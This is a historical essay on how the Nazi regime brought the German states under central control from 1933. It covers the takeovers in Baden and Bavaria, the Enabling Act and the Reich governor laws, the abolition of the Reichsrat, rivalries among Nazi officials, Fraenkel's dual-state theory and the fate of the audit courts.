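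Robert Wagner, Baden's Gauleiter, had worked at the party's national headquarters since December and returned to Karlsruhe as commissioner on the morning of 9 March. About 3,000 party men were waiting outside the interior ministry, some with ancient revolvers or carbines slung on string. A Nazi editor who was there later joked that a walking stick would have been enough. Umhauer, the interior minister, handed over his office without objecting. Earlier that morning he had been the only minister not to support a symbolic lawsuit against Wagner's appointment, and Engehausen suspects he hoped for a post in the next government.

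Wagner took control of the police first. He put Karl Pflaumer, a Nazi, in charge of police personnel and made the local SA leader, Hanns Ludin, police chief of Karlsruhe. He also set up an auxiliary force of 500 men, nine tenths of them from the SA and SS. The regular police knew that Nazis had singled out and beaten officers who had investigated the party in earlier years, and they did not resist.

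On 10 March the cabinet resigned, intending to stay on until the parliament could form a new government, as was normal constitutional practice. The next day Wagner used the resignation as grounds to take over the whole government, saying it had increased tension, and had Schmitt arrested. His press office soon gave another reason, saying that important political files had gone missing from Schmitt's ministry (Karlsruhe newspaper report, 14 March, digitised by the Badische Landesbibliothek).

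Engehausen concludes that the takeover succeeded only because Berlin intervened massively, but that the ministers ultimately gave up power voluntarily. "Voluntarily" fits Umhauer but is harsh on Schmitt, who had lost control of the police two days before his arrest. His government's real failure came in February, when it let its police officers join the party that was trying to overthrow it.

### What the Bavarian government had tried

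Held's government, forewarned by the coup against Prussia, tried several defences in February and early March.

The Bavarian government first relied on Hindenburg, who assured it that he had no plans for a Reich commissioner. He may have meant it, but section 2 of the Reichstag Fire Decree had moved the decision from the president to the Reich government, so his assurance no longer protected Bavaria. He could still have withdrawn the decree, but he did not.

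Held's ministers also revived the Bayernwacht, a self-defence organisation founded in 1930. It could reassure supporters and guard meetings, but it was a poor match for Bavaria's strong SA, and the Historisches Lexikon Bayerns does not record it doing anything on 9 March. Calling it out would probably have made matters worse, because a fight between two private armies was the kind of disorder that section 2 described. The government also took a hard line against the Communists to deny Hitler an excuse to intervene, but Frick did not need proof of a Communist threat.

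The boldest plan was to restore the monarchy. Many Bavarians were still attached to the royal family that had ruled until 1918. In February, monarchists and conservatives in Held's party, including its chairman, Fritz Schäffer, argued that Berlin could hardly push aside a king. But making Rupprecht king required an amendment to the Bavarian constitution, which they had no hope of passing. Alternatively, Held could appoint him general state commissioner, an emergency post with wide powers. The monarchists were not keen on this because they wanted a king, and Held set conditions so strict that they amounted to a refusal.

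The monarchists were also divided and badly prepared. Hindenburg cared only about his own former rulers, the Hohenzollerns of Prussia. On 1 March Hitler warned Held that a restoration would lead to a terrible catastrophe. In Berlin, Papen used the idea of a restoration to argue in the cabinet for limits on section 2, but he soon gave way.

Held had refused to work with the Nazis in 1932, but after the election his Bavarian cabinet approved talks on a coalition with them. Hitler also supported the idea, and the coalition's likely leader was Rudolf Buttmann, who headed the Nazi group in the Bavarian parliament. The offer would have been valuable to the Nazis in 1932, but by March 1933 they could expect to take the whole government without it. Hitler was in Berlin planning the next steps in Bavaria with Ernst Röhm, the SA leader, and Adolf Wagner, the Munich Gauleiter.

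### Munich, 9 March 1933

The SA marched and raised flags in other Bavarian towns, including Nuremberg on 8 March, before holding a mass demonstration in Munich on 9 March.

At midday Röhm, Adolf Wagner and Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, called on Held at his offices in the Montgelas Palace. They said the situation was unsettled and demanded that he appoint Franz von Epp as general state commissioner. Epp was a retired general who had once belonged to Held's party and had joined the Nazis in 1928. The appointment would have given him, on Bavaria's own authority, much the same emergency post that the monarchists had wanted for Rupprecht.

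Held called his ministers together at once. They refused to appoint Epp, but offered to form a coalition with the Nazis. In the following hours they tried repeatedly to get help from Berlin and also tried to persuade the army in Munich to intervene. But Hindenburg did not stop Frick, and the army stayed out, as Blomberg had ordered eight days earlier.

In the afternoon the three Nazis returned, this time with Epp, and learned that the cabinet had refused, which ended the negotiations. Frick had already ordered Epp's appointment as Reich commissioner under the decree of 28 February. Nazi officials at the party's Munich headquarters knew about the order that afternoon, several hours before the Bavarian government received it.

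Frick's telegram reached the government at 8.45 in the evening. Held protested, but the Nazis were already celebrating in the streets. SA men had wrecked the publishing house of the Münchener Post, a Social Democratic newspaper. Nazis also attacked former ministers, trade unionists and Jews that day.

Historians do not know why Röhm and the others asked Held to appoint Epp when Berlin was about to do so anyway. Perhaps they and Frick had different plans. They may also have wanted to try Held first, because a commissioner he had appointed himself would have been much harder to challenge. Held's refusal denied the Nazis that advantage but delayed them by less than a day.

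### From police powers to the whole government

Epp's appointment did not legally remove Held. Epp's powers covered only public order, and Held's cabinet remained in office, so talks about a new government went on for several days, with Hitler taking part.

Epp ignored these limits. He immediately appointed commissioners who took over the work of the ministries, and the ministers kept their titles but no longer made the decisions. Braun's cabinet had been in much the same position in Prussia after October 1932, although Braun had the support of a court ruling.

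On 15 March Held left for Switzerland on health grounds. He wrote in letters, not entirely clearly, that he was giving up his duties for the time being. On 16 March, a week after the telegram, Epp made himself acting minister-president. He ignored the legal procedure, and the decree gave him no right to take the office. The only people who could have objected effectively were in Berlin, and they were pleased. Hitler had told his ministers on 15 March that the upheaval in Bavaria was perhaps the most thorough in the south.

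Epp's acting ministers included Adolf Wagner for the interior and Hans Frank, a Nazi lawyer, for justice. Himmler took over the political police and before the end of the month set up a concentration camp at Dachau, outside Munich. Röhm placed SA special commissioners in all the government and district offices and some town halls, where they watched officials who had worked under Held. Epp held the highest office but later proved a weak Reich governor, and Wagner, Himmler and Röhm had organisations of their own.

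## The laws that placed the states under Reich governors, March 1933 to February 1934

By the middle of March 1933 Nazis controlled every state government, but many had a weak legal claim to office. Epp in Munich and Robert Wagner in Karlsruhe, for example, had gone far beyond the temporary powers over public order that the Reichstag Fire Decree allowed. Over the next eleven months Hitler's government made the takeovers permanent through a series of short laws. It first needed the power to change the constitution, which only the Reichstag and the Reichsrat could grant.

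### The Enabling Act of 23 March 1933

An enabling act is a law by which a parliament lets the government legislate in its place. The Reichstag had passed two in late 1923, during the hyperinflation. Hitler had demanded one in November 1932, in failed talks about joining the government, and his cabinet discussed the idea at its first meeting, on 30 January 1933.

*Das Ermächtigungsgesetz vom 24. März 1933* (Schneider 1953) uses the cabinet minutes to show how the plan grew over the following weeks. Frick's proposal of 15 March followed the law of December 1923 almost word for word and would have let the government take the "measures" it thought necessary. The draft that the cabinet approved on 20 March would let the government pass full laws, including the budget, and these laws could depart from the constitution.

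Amending the constitution required two thirds of the Reichstag's 647 members to attend and two thirds of those present to vote in favour. The government kept out the 81 Communists, most of whom it had arrested. If the Social Democrats and the Bavarian People's Party had also stayed away, too few members would have been present for a valid vote. Frick therefore proposed changing the rules of procedure so that anyone absent without an excuse would count as present, with Göring, as the Reichstag's president, deciding who had an excuse. Only the Social Democrats opposed the change when the Reichstag met on 23 March. Schneider calls the change a clear breach of the constitution, though it did not affect the result because 538 members voted.

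Hitler also needed the Centre Party's 73 votes. He told his cabinet that the party's negotiators had asked only for a small committee to receive regular reports on how the government used its powers. The foreign minister suggested putting the agreement in writing, but apparently nobody did. According to Brüning, the former chancellor, the Centre also asked for a letter promising to restore the civil liberties that the Fire Decree had suspended. Hitler and Frick agreed orally and later said that the letter had been delivered, but it never arrived. Brüning remembered these exchanges happening between the bill's readings. Schneider thinks they must have happened earlier, probably in a three-hour break after Hitler's speech, because the second reading lasted about three minutes and the third about one.

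In that speech Hitler promised that the law would not threaten the existence of the Reichstag or the Reichsrat, that the president would keep his rights and that the states would not be abolished. Ludwig Kaas, the Centre's chairman, cited these assurances when he announced his party's support. Otto Wels, speaking for the Social Democrats, opposed the bill, although the police were already holding nine of the party's deputies. Every other party voted for it, and it passed by 444 votes to 94. Göring had calculated the required majority as if the Communists had never won their seats, but the bill would have passed on a correct count too.

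The Reichsrat met the same evening in the library of Frick's ministry, and Frick chaired the meeting. Its delegates agreed unanimously, without discussion, not to object. Hindenburg signed the law on 24 March, and Joseph Goebbels wrote in his diary, "Now we are also constitutionally the masters of the Reich" (quoted in Morsey 1992, *Das Ermächtigungsgesetz vom 24. März 1933*).

### The Reichsrat's consent

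The Reichsrat's vote was the most legally doubtful step in the process. The Reichsrat too had to approve constitutional amendments by two thirds, so 23 of its 66 votes could have stopped the bill. In October 1932 the State Court had held that a Reich commissioner could not cast a state's votes there, because he depended on the government that the Reichsrat was supposed to check. On 23 March Commissioner Papen instructed the 13 delegates of the Prussian government, and Commissioner Killinger controlled Saxony's seven votes. Schneider, who says nobody had raised the point before him, counts these 20 votes as invalid. He lacked the records to say whether enough other votes were invalid to change the result. Bavaria's 11 votes may well have been invalid too, since Epp had made himself acting minister-president only a week earlier.

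If the state governments that fell in March had survived until 23 March, they could together have blocked the Enabling Act in the Reichsrat. Bavaria and Saxony held 18 votes between them, and the seven other states had at least one each. On 15 March Meissner, the head of Hindenburg's office, warned the cabinet that the bill might run into trouble in the Reichsrat, and Hitler replied that he expected to overcome it. But it is far from certain that the old governments would have used their veto. The Centre and the Bavarian People's Party, which had led the governments in Stuttgart, Karlsruhe and Munich, voted for the bill in the Reichstag.

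### The written limits

The act, whose official title Tschentscher translates as *Law to Redress the Emergency of Nation and Empire* (1933), had five articles. Article 2 allowed government laws to depart from the constitution unless they concerned the institution of the Reichstag or the Reichsrat "as such", and it left the president's rights untouched. Article 5 set two expiry conditions. Some of these limits came from the laws of 1923 and others were concessions that Hitler's government made to get the bill through, but none of them lasted.

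| Written limit | What became of it |
|---|---|
| The act lapses if another government replaces the present one | Alfred Hugenberg, the German Nationalist leader, left the cabinet in June 1933, but lawyers treated it as the same government while Hitler was chancellor |
| The act lapses on 1 April 1937 | The Reichstag extended it in 1937 and 1939, and Hitler extended it by his own decree in 1943 |
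| Government laws may not concern the Reichstag as such | A government law of 14 July 1933 banned every party except the Nazi Party |
| Government laws may not concern the Reichsrat as such | A government law abolished it on 14 February 1934 |
| The president's rights remain unaffected | A government law merged his office with the chancellor's on 1 August 1934, the day before Hindenburg died |

The limits had two weaknesses from the start. Article 2 protected the existence of the two chambers but not their membership or their work, so the government could respect the wording while emptying them. The act also named no one to decide whether a government law had crossed a limit. The State Court might have done so, but it had stopped functioning in February. Hindenburg could no longer refuse to sign a bad law, because under Article 3 the chancellor signed government laws himself.

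Hitler had told the Reichstag that he would use the Enabling Act only for vital measures. His government passed 218 laws under it in 1933, while the Reichstag passed only seven more laws before the regime fell. Some legal scholars made this easier by writing that the act's limits should be interpreted in light of the new constitutional order and that the lawmakers' original intention no longer mattered.

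The government had the police and the SA behind it, but it still cared a great deal about legal form. Arnold Brecht, the official who had spoken for Braun's government in the Reichsrat, thought that judges and civil servants would probably have defended the republic against an open coup, but felt they had to obey once the president had appointed Hitler and the Reichstag had passed the Enabling Act. Schneider agrees with him. The claim is hard to test, because every takeover of a state since July 1932 had at least a presidential decree behind it, but it fits what officials in Berlin, Karlsruhe and Munich did.

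### The law of 31 March: new parliaments without an election

A week after Hindenburg signed the Enabling Act, the cabinet used it to legislate for the states. The Reich government's *Vorläufiges Gesetz zur Gleichschaltung der Länder mit dem Reich* (1933), or provisional law for the coordination of the states with the Reich, dealt first with the state cabinets and then with the parliaments that were supposed to control them.

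Section 1 allowed state cabinets to pass state laws themselves, including budgets and laws on borrowing. Under section 2 these laws could depart from the state constitution when the cabinet was reorganising the administration or redistributing responsibilities. Section 3 removed the parliaments' say over treaties on matters of state law. In effect each state cabinet received its own enabling act, granted by Berlin rather than by the parliament that was losing its powers. Section 2 also barred state cabinets from touching the institution of the legislatures "as such", a reassurance repeated almost word for word from the Enabling Act.

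Section 4 dissolved every state parliament except Prussia's, which voters had elected on 5 March. Officials had until 15 April to refill the parliaments in proportion to each party's votes in that state in the Reichstag election held the same day as Prussia's. They could not give seats to the Communists or to lists that stood in for them. In Baden, where the Nazis had held only six seats, their share of the seats now exceeded their share of the March vote because the Communists got none. Sections 12 to 16 did the same to town and district councils, with a deadline of 30 April.

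This had some appeal as an argument about democracy, because several of the old parliaments were deadlocked or out of date. But the people who voted on 5 March were choosing a Reichstag, and they voted while the police were arresting Communists under an emergency decree. A week later the Nazis already governed Baden and Bavaria, so the parties could not campaign on who should govern those states.

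Section 8 seemed to secure the new parliaments by treating them as elected for four years and banning early dissolution, but Section 11 provided that if the Reichstag was dissolved, the state parliaments were dissolved with it. A state could no longer call an early election, but Berlin could end all the state parliaments at once by dissolving the Reichstag. Section 10 cancelled the Communists' seats in the Reichstag and the Prussian parliament. Göring had already left those seats out of his count on 23 March, eight days before any law allowed him to.

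The Nazis and their allies now controlled the state parliaments, where they held many more seats than before, and the state cabinets no longer needed parliamentary approval to pass laws.

### The law of 7 April: the Reich governors

A Nazi state cabinet could still disobey Berlin, and several of the new ministers had strong local followings. The second coordination law therefore placed a permanent Reich governor (Reichsstatthalter) above each state government outside Prussia to make sure that the state followed the chancellor's policy. Tschentscher's *Second Law for the Enforced Alignment of the States with the Empire* (1933) contains extracts from the original version, and the Reich government's *Zweites Gesetz zur Gleichschaltung der Länder mit dem Reich* (1933) contains an amended version of October 1933.

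Section 1 gave the governor five powers that had belonged to the states:

- He appointed and dismissed the head of the state government, and the other ministers on that person's proposal.
- He could dissolve the state parliament and call new elections.
- He signed and published state laws, including those that the cabinet made without parliament.
- On the cabinet's proposal, he appointed and dismissed senior state officials and judges.
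- He could pardon offenders.

The Reich governor could chair state cabinet meetings. Section 4 banned state parliaments from passing votes of no confidence in ministers. A state government now needed the governor's confidence instead of its parliament's.

One of the governor's five powers, dissolving the state parliament, had little use at first because section 8 of the March law ruled out early dissolution until 1937. The state governments also kept their votes in the Reichsrat, though the governors now chose the ministers who controlled those votes.

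Governors depended on Hitler even more than ministers depended on governors. The president appointed them on the chancellor's proposal and could recall them in the same way at any time. The original law gave them a term as long as the state parliament's, but the October amendment removed it. The Reich paid their salaries, and they could not sit in a state cabinet. States with fewer than two million inhabitants could share a governor. Section 6 repealed every conflicting clause of the Reich and state constitutions in one sentence, without listing them.

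Section 5 made an exception for Prussia, where the chancellor himself held the governor's powers. On 10 April Hitler named Göring minister-president, which ended Papen's control of Prussia, and later that month he passed most of the governor's powers to Göring. Hitler had now joined the Reich and Prussian governments, as Papen had tried to do in 1932, but he did it by ordinary government law and excluded Papen.

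### The civil service law of the same day

The governors' power over officials mattered because of another law that the cabinet passed on 7 April. The Reich government's *Gesetz zur Wiederherstellung des Berufsbeamtentums* (1933), the law for the restoration of the professional civil service, allowed the authorities to dismiss officials of the Reich, the states, the towns and other public bodies even where existing law gave no grounds for it. Other clauses targeted officials of Jewish descent, with exceptions that included front-line veterans, and officials whose political record cast doubt on their loyalty to the new state.

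The law removed the main protection that had allowed an official to say no. Any state minister could now start proceedings against a district official or a teacher, and the governor decided doubtful cases. Martin Mutschmann, the governor of Saxony, said in September 1933 that he had carried out 2,000 dismissals, according to the study *Die Gauleiter im Gefüge von Staat und Partei*.

Hitler's government applied the law unevenly. A former ministry official told Schneider that personnel departments had instructions from the top to spare members of the Centre Party. Schneider thinks Hitler may have promised this in the talks over the Enabling Act. If so, the Centre secured protection for its own members by voting for an act that left everyone else unprotected.

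### Who became a governor

Hitler's German Nationalist partners hoped for some of the new posts and got none. The first went to Epp in Bavaria on 10 April. He was not a Gauleiter, and *Die Gauleiter im Gefüge von Staat und Partei* suggests that he was chosen for this reason, because none of Bavaria's more ambitious Gauleiter would have accepted another as his superior.

In May Hitler had ten Gauleiter appointed to the remaining 15 states:

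| Governor | States |
|---|---|
| Fritz Sauckel | Thuringia |
| Carl Röver | Bremen and Oldenburg |
| Jakob Sprenger | Hesse |
| Martin Mutschmann | Saxony |
| Wilhelm Murr | Württemberg |
| Robert Wagner | Baden |
| Wilhelm Loeper | Brunswick and Anhalt |
| Alfred Meyer | Lippe and Schaumburg-Lippe |
| Karl Kaufmann | Hamburg |
| Friedrich Hildebrandt | Lübeck and the two Mecklenburg states |

Some of these choices caused trouble inside the party. Kaufmann and Röver both had claims to Bremen, and Hitler seems to have hesitated over Hildebrandt because of earlier experience with him. Several of the ten gladly gave up a post at the head of a state government to become governor, because many people expected Berlin to abolish the state governments soon and leave the governors in charge. Murr, for example, had been Württemberg's state president for less than two months, and that office lapsed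 when he became governor.

Prussia had no Reich governor other than Hitler, but Göring replaced the heads of all its provinces between March and June. Only about half of the new heads were Gauleiter. Where a province covered several party regions, Göring usually avoided a quarrel by choosing an SA leader or a sympathetic nobleman. In Hanover, for example, where three Gauleiter had a claim, he appointed the SA leader Viktor Lutze.

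By 1935 most Gauleiter held high state office. Of the 30 then serving, ten were Reich governors, six ran Prussian provinces, two were Reich ministers, two headed Bavarian districts, one was a Bavarian minister and one was Reich commissioner for the Saar. The other eight had no such post. One of them, Julius Streicher, had declined to head a Bavarian district because he thought he could control its officials better from outside.

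In most of the states, the governor was also a Gauleiter, which gave Hitler two means of control. The governor owed one office to Hitler as chancellor and the other to Hitler as party leader, and Hitler could remove him from both. The ministers, officials and local party in those states all answered to the governor, at least on paper.

### From the one-party state to the Reconstruction Law

During the summer the government removed the other parties from the parliaments it had just refilled. The Social Democrats were the largest remaining opposition party, and their deputies still in the Reichstag had voted for a foreign policy statement by Hitler on 17 May. Frick nevertheless had the police suppress the party in June. On 7 July he cancelled its seats in the Reichstag and the state parliaments with the *Ordinance to Assure State Government* (1933). He based the ordinance on section 18 of the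 March law, which let the interior minister issue rules to supplement and implement that law.

The ordinance also annulled the election of Social Democrats to unpaid posts on state administrative courts and official committees, where laymen helped decide disputes with the authorities. A week later the Nazi Party became the only legal party.

On 14 October Hitler dissolved the Reichstag, which under section 11 of the March law also dissolved the state parliaments. Voters chose a new Reichstag from a single list on 12 November, but no state elected a new parliament.

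On 1 December, the Law to Secure the Unity of Party and State turned the Nazi Party from a private association whose leaders held public offices into a public corporation. The law declared the party inseparable from the state and let Hitler alone set its statutes. Rudolf Hess, Hitler's deputy in the party, and Röhm, the SA's chief of staff, joined the Reich cabinet. Party and SA courts could jail their members, and state authorities had to assist them. The law gave the state no corresponding power to supervise the party.

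On 30 January 1934, a year after Hitler became chancellor, the Reichstag passed the *Law About the Reconstruction of the Empire* (1934) with no debate and no votes against. Its three readings took less than five minutes. A Swiss diplomat who watched from the gallery wrote that the law's consequences could hardly be foreseen, in a report now held in Dodis, an online collection of Swiss diplomatic documents. The preamble cited the November 1933 election as proof that the German people had become an inseparable unity.

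Article 1 abolished the state parliaments, which had not met since October at the latest. Article 2 transferred the states' sovereign powers to the Reich and put their governments under the Reich government. Article 3 placed the governors under the supervision of the interior minister, which disappointed the governors who had expected to answer to Hitler alone. Article 4 allowed the Reich government to make new constitutional law, with no exceptions. Ten months earlier Hitler had promised the Reichstag that the states would continue to exist, and they did, but as administrative districts. In April 1936 the American political scientist Roger Wells judged in *The Liquidation of the German Länder* that their liquidation was "substantially complete".

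### Did the abolition of the Reichsrat break the Enabling Act?

The Reichsrat represented states that no longer had any powers of their own. On 14 February 1934 the cabinet abolished it with the *Law About the Abolishment of the Senate* (1934), as Tschentscher translates the title. The law ended the Reichsrat's part in legislation and administration, and the responsible minister took over any decisions it had made on its own. Only Hitler and Frick signed the law.

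There is a simple case that this broke the Enabling Act, since Article 2 barred the government from passing laws about the institution of the Reichsrat as such, and the February law abolished it. Schneider writes that the Reichsrat agreed to its own abolition, but the February law records only a decision of the Reich government. The January law recorded the Reichsrat's unanimous consent but did not mention abolition.

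The government's defenders can answer that Article 2 no longer applied. The Reichstag had passed the January law as a constitutional amendment, with the Reichsrat's approval, so it was not a government law under the Enabling Act. Its Article 4 gave the government a new power without the old exceptions. Most constitutional lawyers of the 1920s would have accepted such an amendment. Gerhard Anschütz, who argued Prussia's case in 1932, held that a two-thirds majority could change anything in the constitution, including the form of government. Carl Schmitt, who argued for the Reich, had written in 1928 that amendments could not destroy the constitution's basic structure, and gave the federal system as an example. Schmitt's was a minority view in 1934, though West Germany's constitution of 1949 adopted his principle.

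The defenders are right that, on the wording alone, the February law relied on a newer and wider power and did not have to satisfy Article 2. But their argument depends entirely on the January law, which had the same flaw as the Enabling Act. Under the State Court's 1932 reasoning, only governments independent of the Reich could cast the states' votes. By January 1934, Hitler's governors could dismiss every state government under a law that itself rested on the Enabling Act. If delegates from such governments could not give valid consent, the January amendment was invalid and the abolition of the Reichsrat was illegal.

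No German court ruled on this while the regime lasted. In 1952 the Federal Court of Justice, West Germany's highest civil court, had to consider whether the Enabling Act had been valid. It held that a successful revolution can create binding law, and did not decide whether the act had complied with the constitution of 1919. Schneider thought the holding went too far. He argued that a seizure of power does not make law until the people concerned freely accept it, so he gave great weight to the Reichstag's vote and Hindenburg's signature.

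## What the surviving offices could still do, 1934 to 1945

The Reconstruction Law of January 1934 took away the states' powers but left most of their offices in place. Bavaria still had a Reich governor, a minister-president, ministries and an audit court that checked the government's accounts. In *Finanzkontrolle in Bayern unterm Hakenkreuz 1933*, a history of that audit court, Heydenreuter (2012) notes that the numbers of officials and ministries hardly changed under the Nazis. But an office now gave its holder little power unless he also had a following in the party or could get Hitler's backing.

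### Epp and Adolf Wagner

Formally, Epp was the most powerful man in Bavaria. As Reich governor he appointed the ministers and senior officials and signed the state's laws. On 12 April 1933 he appointed a cabinet under Ludwig Siebert, a former mayor of Lindau, who also took the finance ministry. Adolf Wagner, the Gauleiter of Munich and Upper Bavaria, stayed at the interior ministry and became Siebert's deputy.

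Peter Hüttenberger's *Die Gauleiter im Gefüge von Staat und Partei* treats Bavaria as the example of how little a governor's powers meant without a party organisation behind them. Epp held a senior party title but had no region, so no local party officials owed him their positions. Wagner controlled the party in the state capital and soon outmanoeuvred Epp with ease.

Epp, the Reich governor of Bavaria, had the last word on appointments and dismissals, but the ministers proposed them and had the staff and the files. The Nazis had also filled many important posts in March 1933, before there was a governor, and Epp could hardly dismiss those men without a scandal in the party. Two of the ministers, Siebert and Wagner, did not tell him about much of what they were doing. In September 1933 he admitted to the other governors that senior appointments took up all his time and that he could not deal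 with the middle and lower ranks as well.

A governor who also led a party region was better able to resist the SA's special commissioners. In Württemberg, Murr was both governor and Gauleiter, and he banned such commissioners on 13 June 1933. In Bavaria, Röhm had placed them in the district offices. Epp, a governor without a party region, and Siebert tried to remove them that summer and failed. Röhm told the cabinet in July that the SA would have to go on taking part in the administration, and the commissioners stayed until Hitler had him shot a year later. Epp's task was harder than Murr's because Röhm's own base was in Munich, but Epp also had no followers of his own to use against him.

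In 1936 Epp wanted the Bavarian economics ministry to go to Hans Dauser, the state secretary already running it, but he gave way after talking with Hitler and Frick. That November Hitler gave the economics ministry to Siebert and the education ministry to Wagner, so the two men now held every ministerial post in Bavaria.

Wagner and Siebert could not stand each other. Wagner told the Reich finance minister in February 1938 that he could hardly go on working with Siebert, and in April Hitler sent his deputy Hess to calm them down. According to Siebert's note of the meeting, Wagner had complained that Siebert never told him anything, and Siebert replied that he had the same complaint about Wagner. Heydenreuter thinks that Hitler knowingly let the quarrel continue.

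Wagner's power had limits too. In March 1933 he put Himmler in charge of Bavaria's political police, which formally belonged to Wagner's ministry. By October 1935 he had to tell his cabinet colleagues that Berlin was running the force and that it was "in fact no longer a state authority". Wagner's regional organisation let him beat Epp, but he lost the police to Himmler, who had a national one.

### The governors' conference of 28 September 1933

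Epp was the weakest governor, but others also found that the office gave them less power than they had expected. Hüttenberger concludes that the end of the state parliaments helped the state cabinets more than the governors. The governor had to sign state laws, but not the ordinances that ministries issued on their own authority. This mattered little while ministers needed parliament to pass a law on anything important. Once the cabinets made the laws themselves, laws and ordinances no longer differed in practice, and a ministry could in theory settle the same question by ordinance without involving the governor.

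The governors raised this problem when they met in Berlin on 28 September 1933. They compared their experiences that morning, with Hans Lammers, the head of Hitler's chancellery, present. Murr doubted that the state governments would reliably carry out Hitler's policy, and wanted the governors to supervise ordinances as well as laws. Robert Wagner and Kaufmann objected to leaving important personnel decisions to the state governments.

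Other governors boasted of their power. Sprenger said that he had the whole administration and police of Hesse "in his fingers". Hildebrandt described how he called in the responsible minister, went through each dismissal with him and signed it jointly. He had also assigned all political trials to Mecklenburg's chief prosecutor, and discussed every political charge with him. Mutschmann called the Saxon government a rival government that had to go. Its head was Killinger, the SA leader who had taken over the state in March. Epp was the only governor who did not ask for more power.

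Hitler then told the governors to stay out of the day-to-day running of the states and not to dismiss ministers on their own authority, as Sprenger had just done in Hesse. Frick added that they should not own stakes in local newspapers. Hitler now wanted to end the disorder his followers had created in the spring, and expected the governors to restore the authority of the state. But most of them were Gauleiter and had gained their power through that disorder.

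In January 1934 the Reconstruction Law put the Reich governors under Frick's supervision. When they complained to Hitler that March, he told them to think of themselves as "viceroys of the Reich" and to make what they could of the position. Some did. Mutschmann got rid of Killinger after Hitler's purge of the SA that summer. Sauckel, who found little to do as governor of Thuringia, bought an exhibition building in Berlin to promote the state's products and set up a fund to build houses for families the Nazis considered "racially valuable".

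### The dual state and the competing power centres

Historians have two main explanations of a system in which offices, laws and courts survived but often decided nothing. The older comes from Ernst Fraenkel, a Social Democratic lawyer who practised in Berlin until he fled in 1938. He published *The Dual State* in the United States in 1941.

Fraenkel argued that Germany had two states at once. In the "normative state", officials and judges applied statutes much as before. A landlord could sue for rent, a company could enforce a contract, and a taxpayer could challenge an assessment. Fraenkel thought the normative state survived largely because a capitalist economy needs predictable rules. In the "prerogative state", the police and the party did whatever they thought politically necessary, without legal limits.

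The two sides were not equal, because the political authorities decided which side a case belonged to. A judge could rule on a matter only until the police declared it political, and nobody could appeal that decision. Fraenkel regarded the Reichstag Fire Decree as the regime's real constitution. Much of his evidence came from the courts, where judges accepted, for example, that the police could use the decree against church groups as well as Communists. A Prussian law of 1936 then barred the administrative courts from reviewing the orders of the Gestapo, the secret political police.

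The rival explanation starts from the struggles between Nazi leaders. Hüttenberger described the regime as a set of competing power apparatuses, and Martin Broszat gave a similar account in *Der Staat Hitlers* (1969). On this view, the states' powers went to several organisations in Berlin that fought each other, rather than to a strong central government.

The historian Michael Ruck traces these transfers in a chapter of Möller, Wirsching and Ziegler's *Nationalsozialismus in der Region* (1996). Goebbels took over much of cultural policy in 1933. A new Reich education ministry followed in May 1934, the justice ministry completed its takeover of the state courts in April 1935, and Himmler became chief of all German police in June 1936. Frick's interior ministry was supposed to supervise what remained of the states, but it kept losing responsibilities to these rivals. Himmler was nominally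 Frick's subordinate, and replaced him as minister in 1943.

Hitler repeatedly prevented Frick from creating a clear hierarchy. Frick wanted every governor to also head his state's government, so that Frick could control the Gauleiter through their state office. Hitler changed "must" to "may" in the law of 30 January 1935, which made this optional, and in March he ordered the ministries to stop discussing the reorganisation of the Reich. Göring had also opposed Frick's plans, saying they would take at least ten years. The Reich finance minister complained that the Gauleiter were "much more stubborn federalists" than the old minister-presidents. Sauckel answered such criticism by saying that the Berlin ministries were now the ones pursuing their separate interests.

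Ruck rejects the view that Hitler was a weak dictator presiding over an anarchy bound to destroy itself, though this evidence can support it. Despite its internal conflicts, the regime lasted until the Allies defeated it. Hitler left ordinary business to others but kept the decisions that mattered for his plans of conquest. Ruck sees the infighting and Hitler's absolute authority as parts of the same system, because rivals who could not settle a dispute had to turn to him.

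The two explanations are compatible, and each explains some events better. Competition between organisations explains the struggles between Epp and Wagner and between Frick and Himmler well. These make little sense as conflicts between law and lawlessness, because all four men held lawful offices. Fraenkel's theory, unlike competition, explains why a clerk could still enforce the budget rules against a farm office but not against a concentration camp. The government auditors' files contain both kinds of case.

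### The Reich court of audit

A German court of audit examines the government's accounts, traditionally for parliament, and does not try cases. The Reich court of audit, in Potsdam outside Berlin, was independent of the government under a 1922 law, and its members decided important questions by majority vote. Friedrich Saemisch, its president since 1922, was not a Nazi, though he wanted one central system of auditing for the whole country.

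*Hermann Dommach* (Marktanner, 2020), a review of Dommach's history of the Court of Audit, reports that Hitler wrote to Saemisch in 1933 that the court's independence must be preserved. The Bundesarchiv's *Court of Audit of the German Reich (inventory)* records that the court remained an independent authority that year but lost majority voting, and its president could now give instructions to the whole court. The court also had no right to audit the armed forces, which the cabinet exempted on 4 April 1933, or to check how the Nazi Party spent state subsidies.

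The court was therefore still independent of the ministries, but its members were no longer independent of their president. This made little difference while Saemisch was in charge. When he retired in 1938, finance ministry officials pressed for Heinrich Müller, a committed Nazi, and Müller got the post. In March 1941 he agreed with the party's treasurer, Franz Xaver Schwarz, that Schwarz would audit party organisations even when they spent state money, and the court would audit state bodies even when they spent party money. Schwarz said that Hitler had told him, "For the party you are the supreme court of audit."

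### The auditors in Munich

Bavaria had its own audit court until 1937. The state constitution of 1919 gave the court's members the independence of judges and had them report to the Bavarian parliament. Parliament then voted whether to accept the accounts and release the government from further responsibility for them, a step called discharge.

This had not been a strong check even before the Nazis came to power. The court had only six to eight senior members, and it finished its report on the 1929 accounts in November 1932. Parliament had last voted a discharge in February 1928, for the years 1919 to 1923. But parliament could read the reports and question ministers about them in public.

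No senior member of the audit court lost his post under the civil service law in the purge of 1933, and Albert Stenglein remained president although he had belonged to the Bavarian People's Party until that year. None of the ten senior auditors who served between 1933 and the spring of 1937 ever joined the Nazi Party. Heydenreuter suggests that the party did not think the court important enough to bother with.

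After the Bavarian parliament disappeared in 1933, the auditors decided that they still had a duty to report and said so in the prefaces to their next two reports. Some overspending needed parliament's approval, and in 1934 they left that approval to whichever authority might take over parliament's role. The Bavarian cabinet took over the role, and on 24 May 1937 it granted itself discharge for the ten years from 1924 to 1933.

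A Reich law of June 1936 put the auditing of the states under the Reich audit court in Potsdam, and on 1 April 1937 the Bavarian audit court became its Munich branch. The branch had about 45 auditing posts, while the old court had never had more than ten. It also began to check whether spending was economical as well as lawful. All eight senior officials who joined after the change already belonged to the Nazi Party or soon joined it. Heydenreuter calls the change an "audit revolution", and the new branch examined far more than the old court had.

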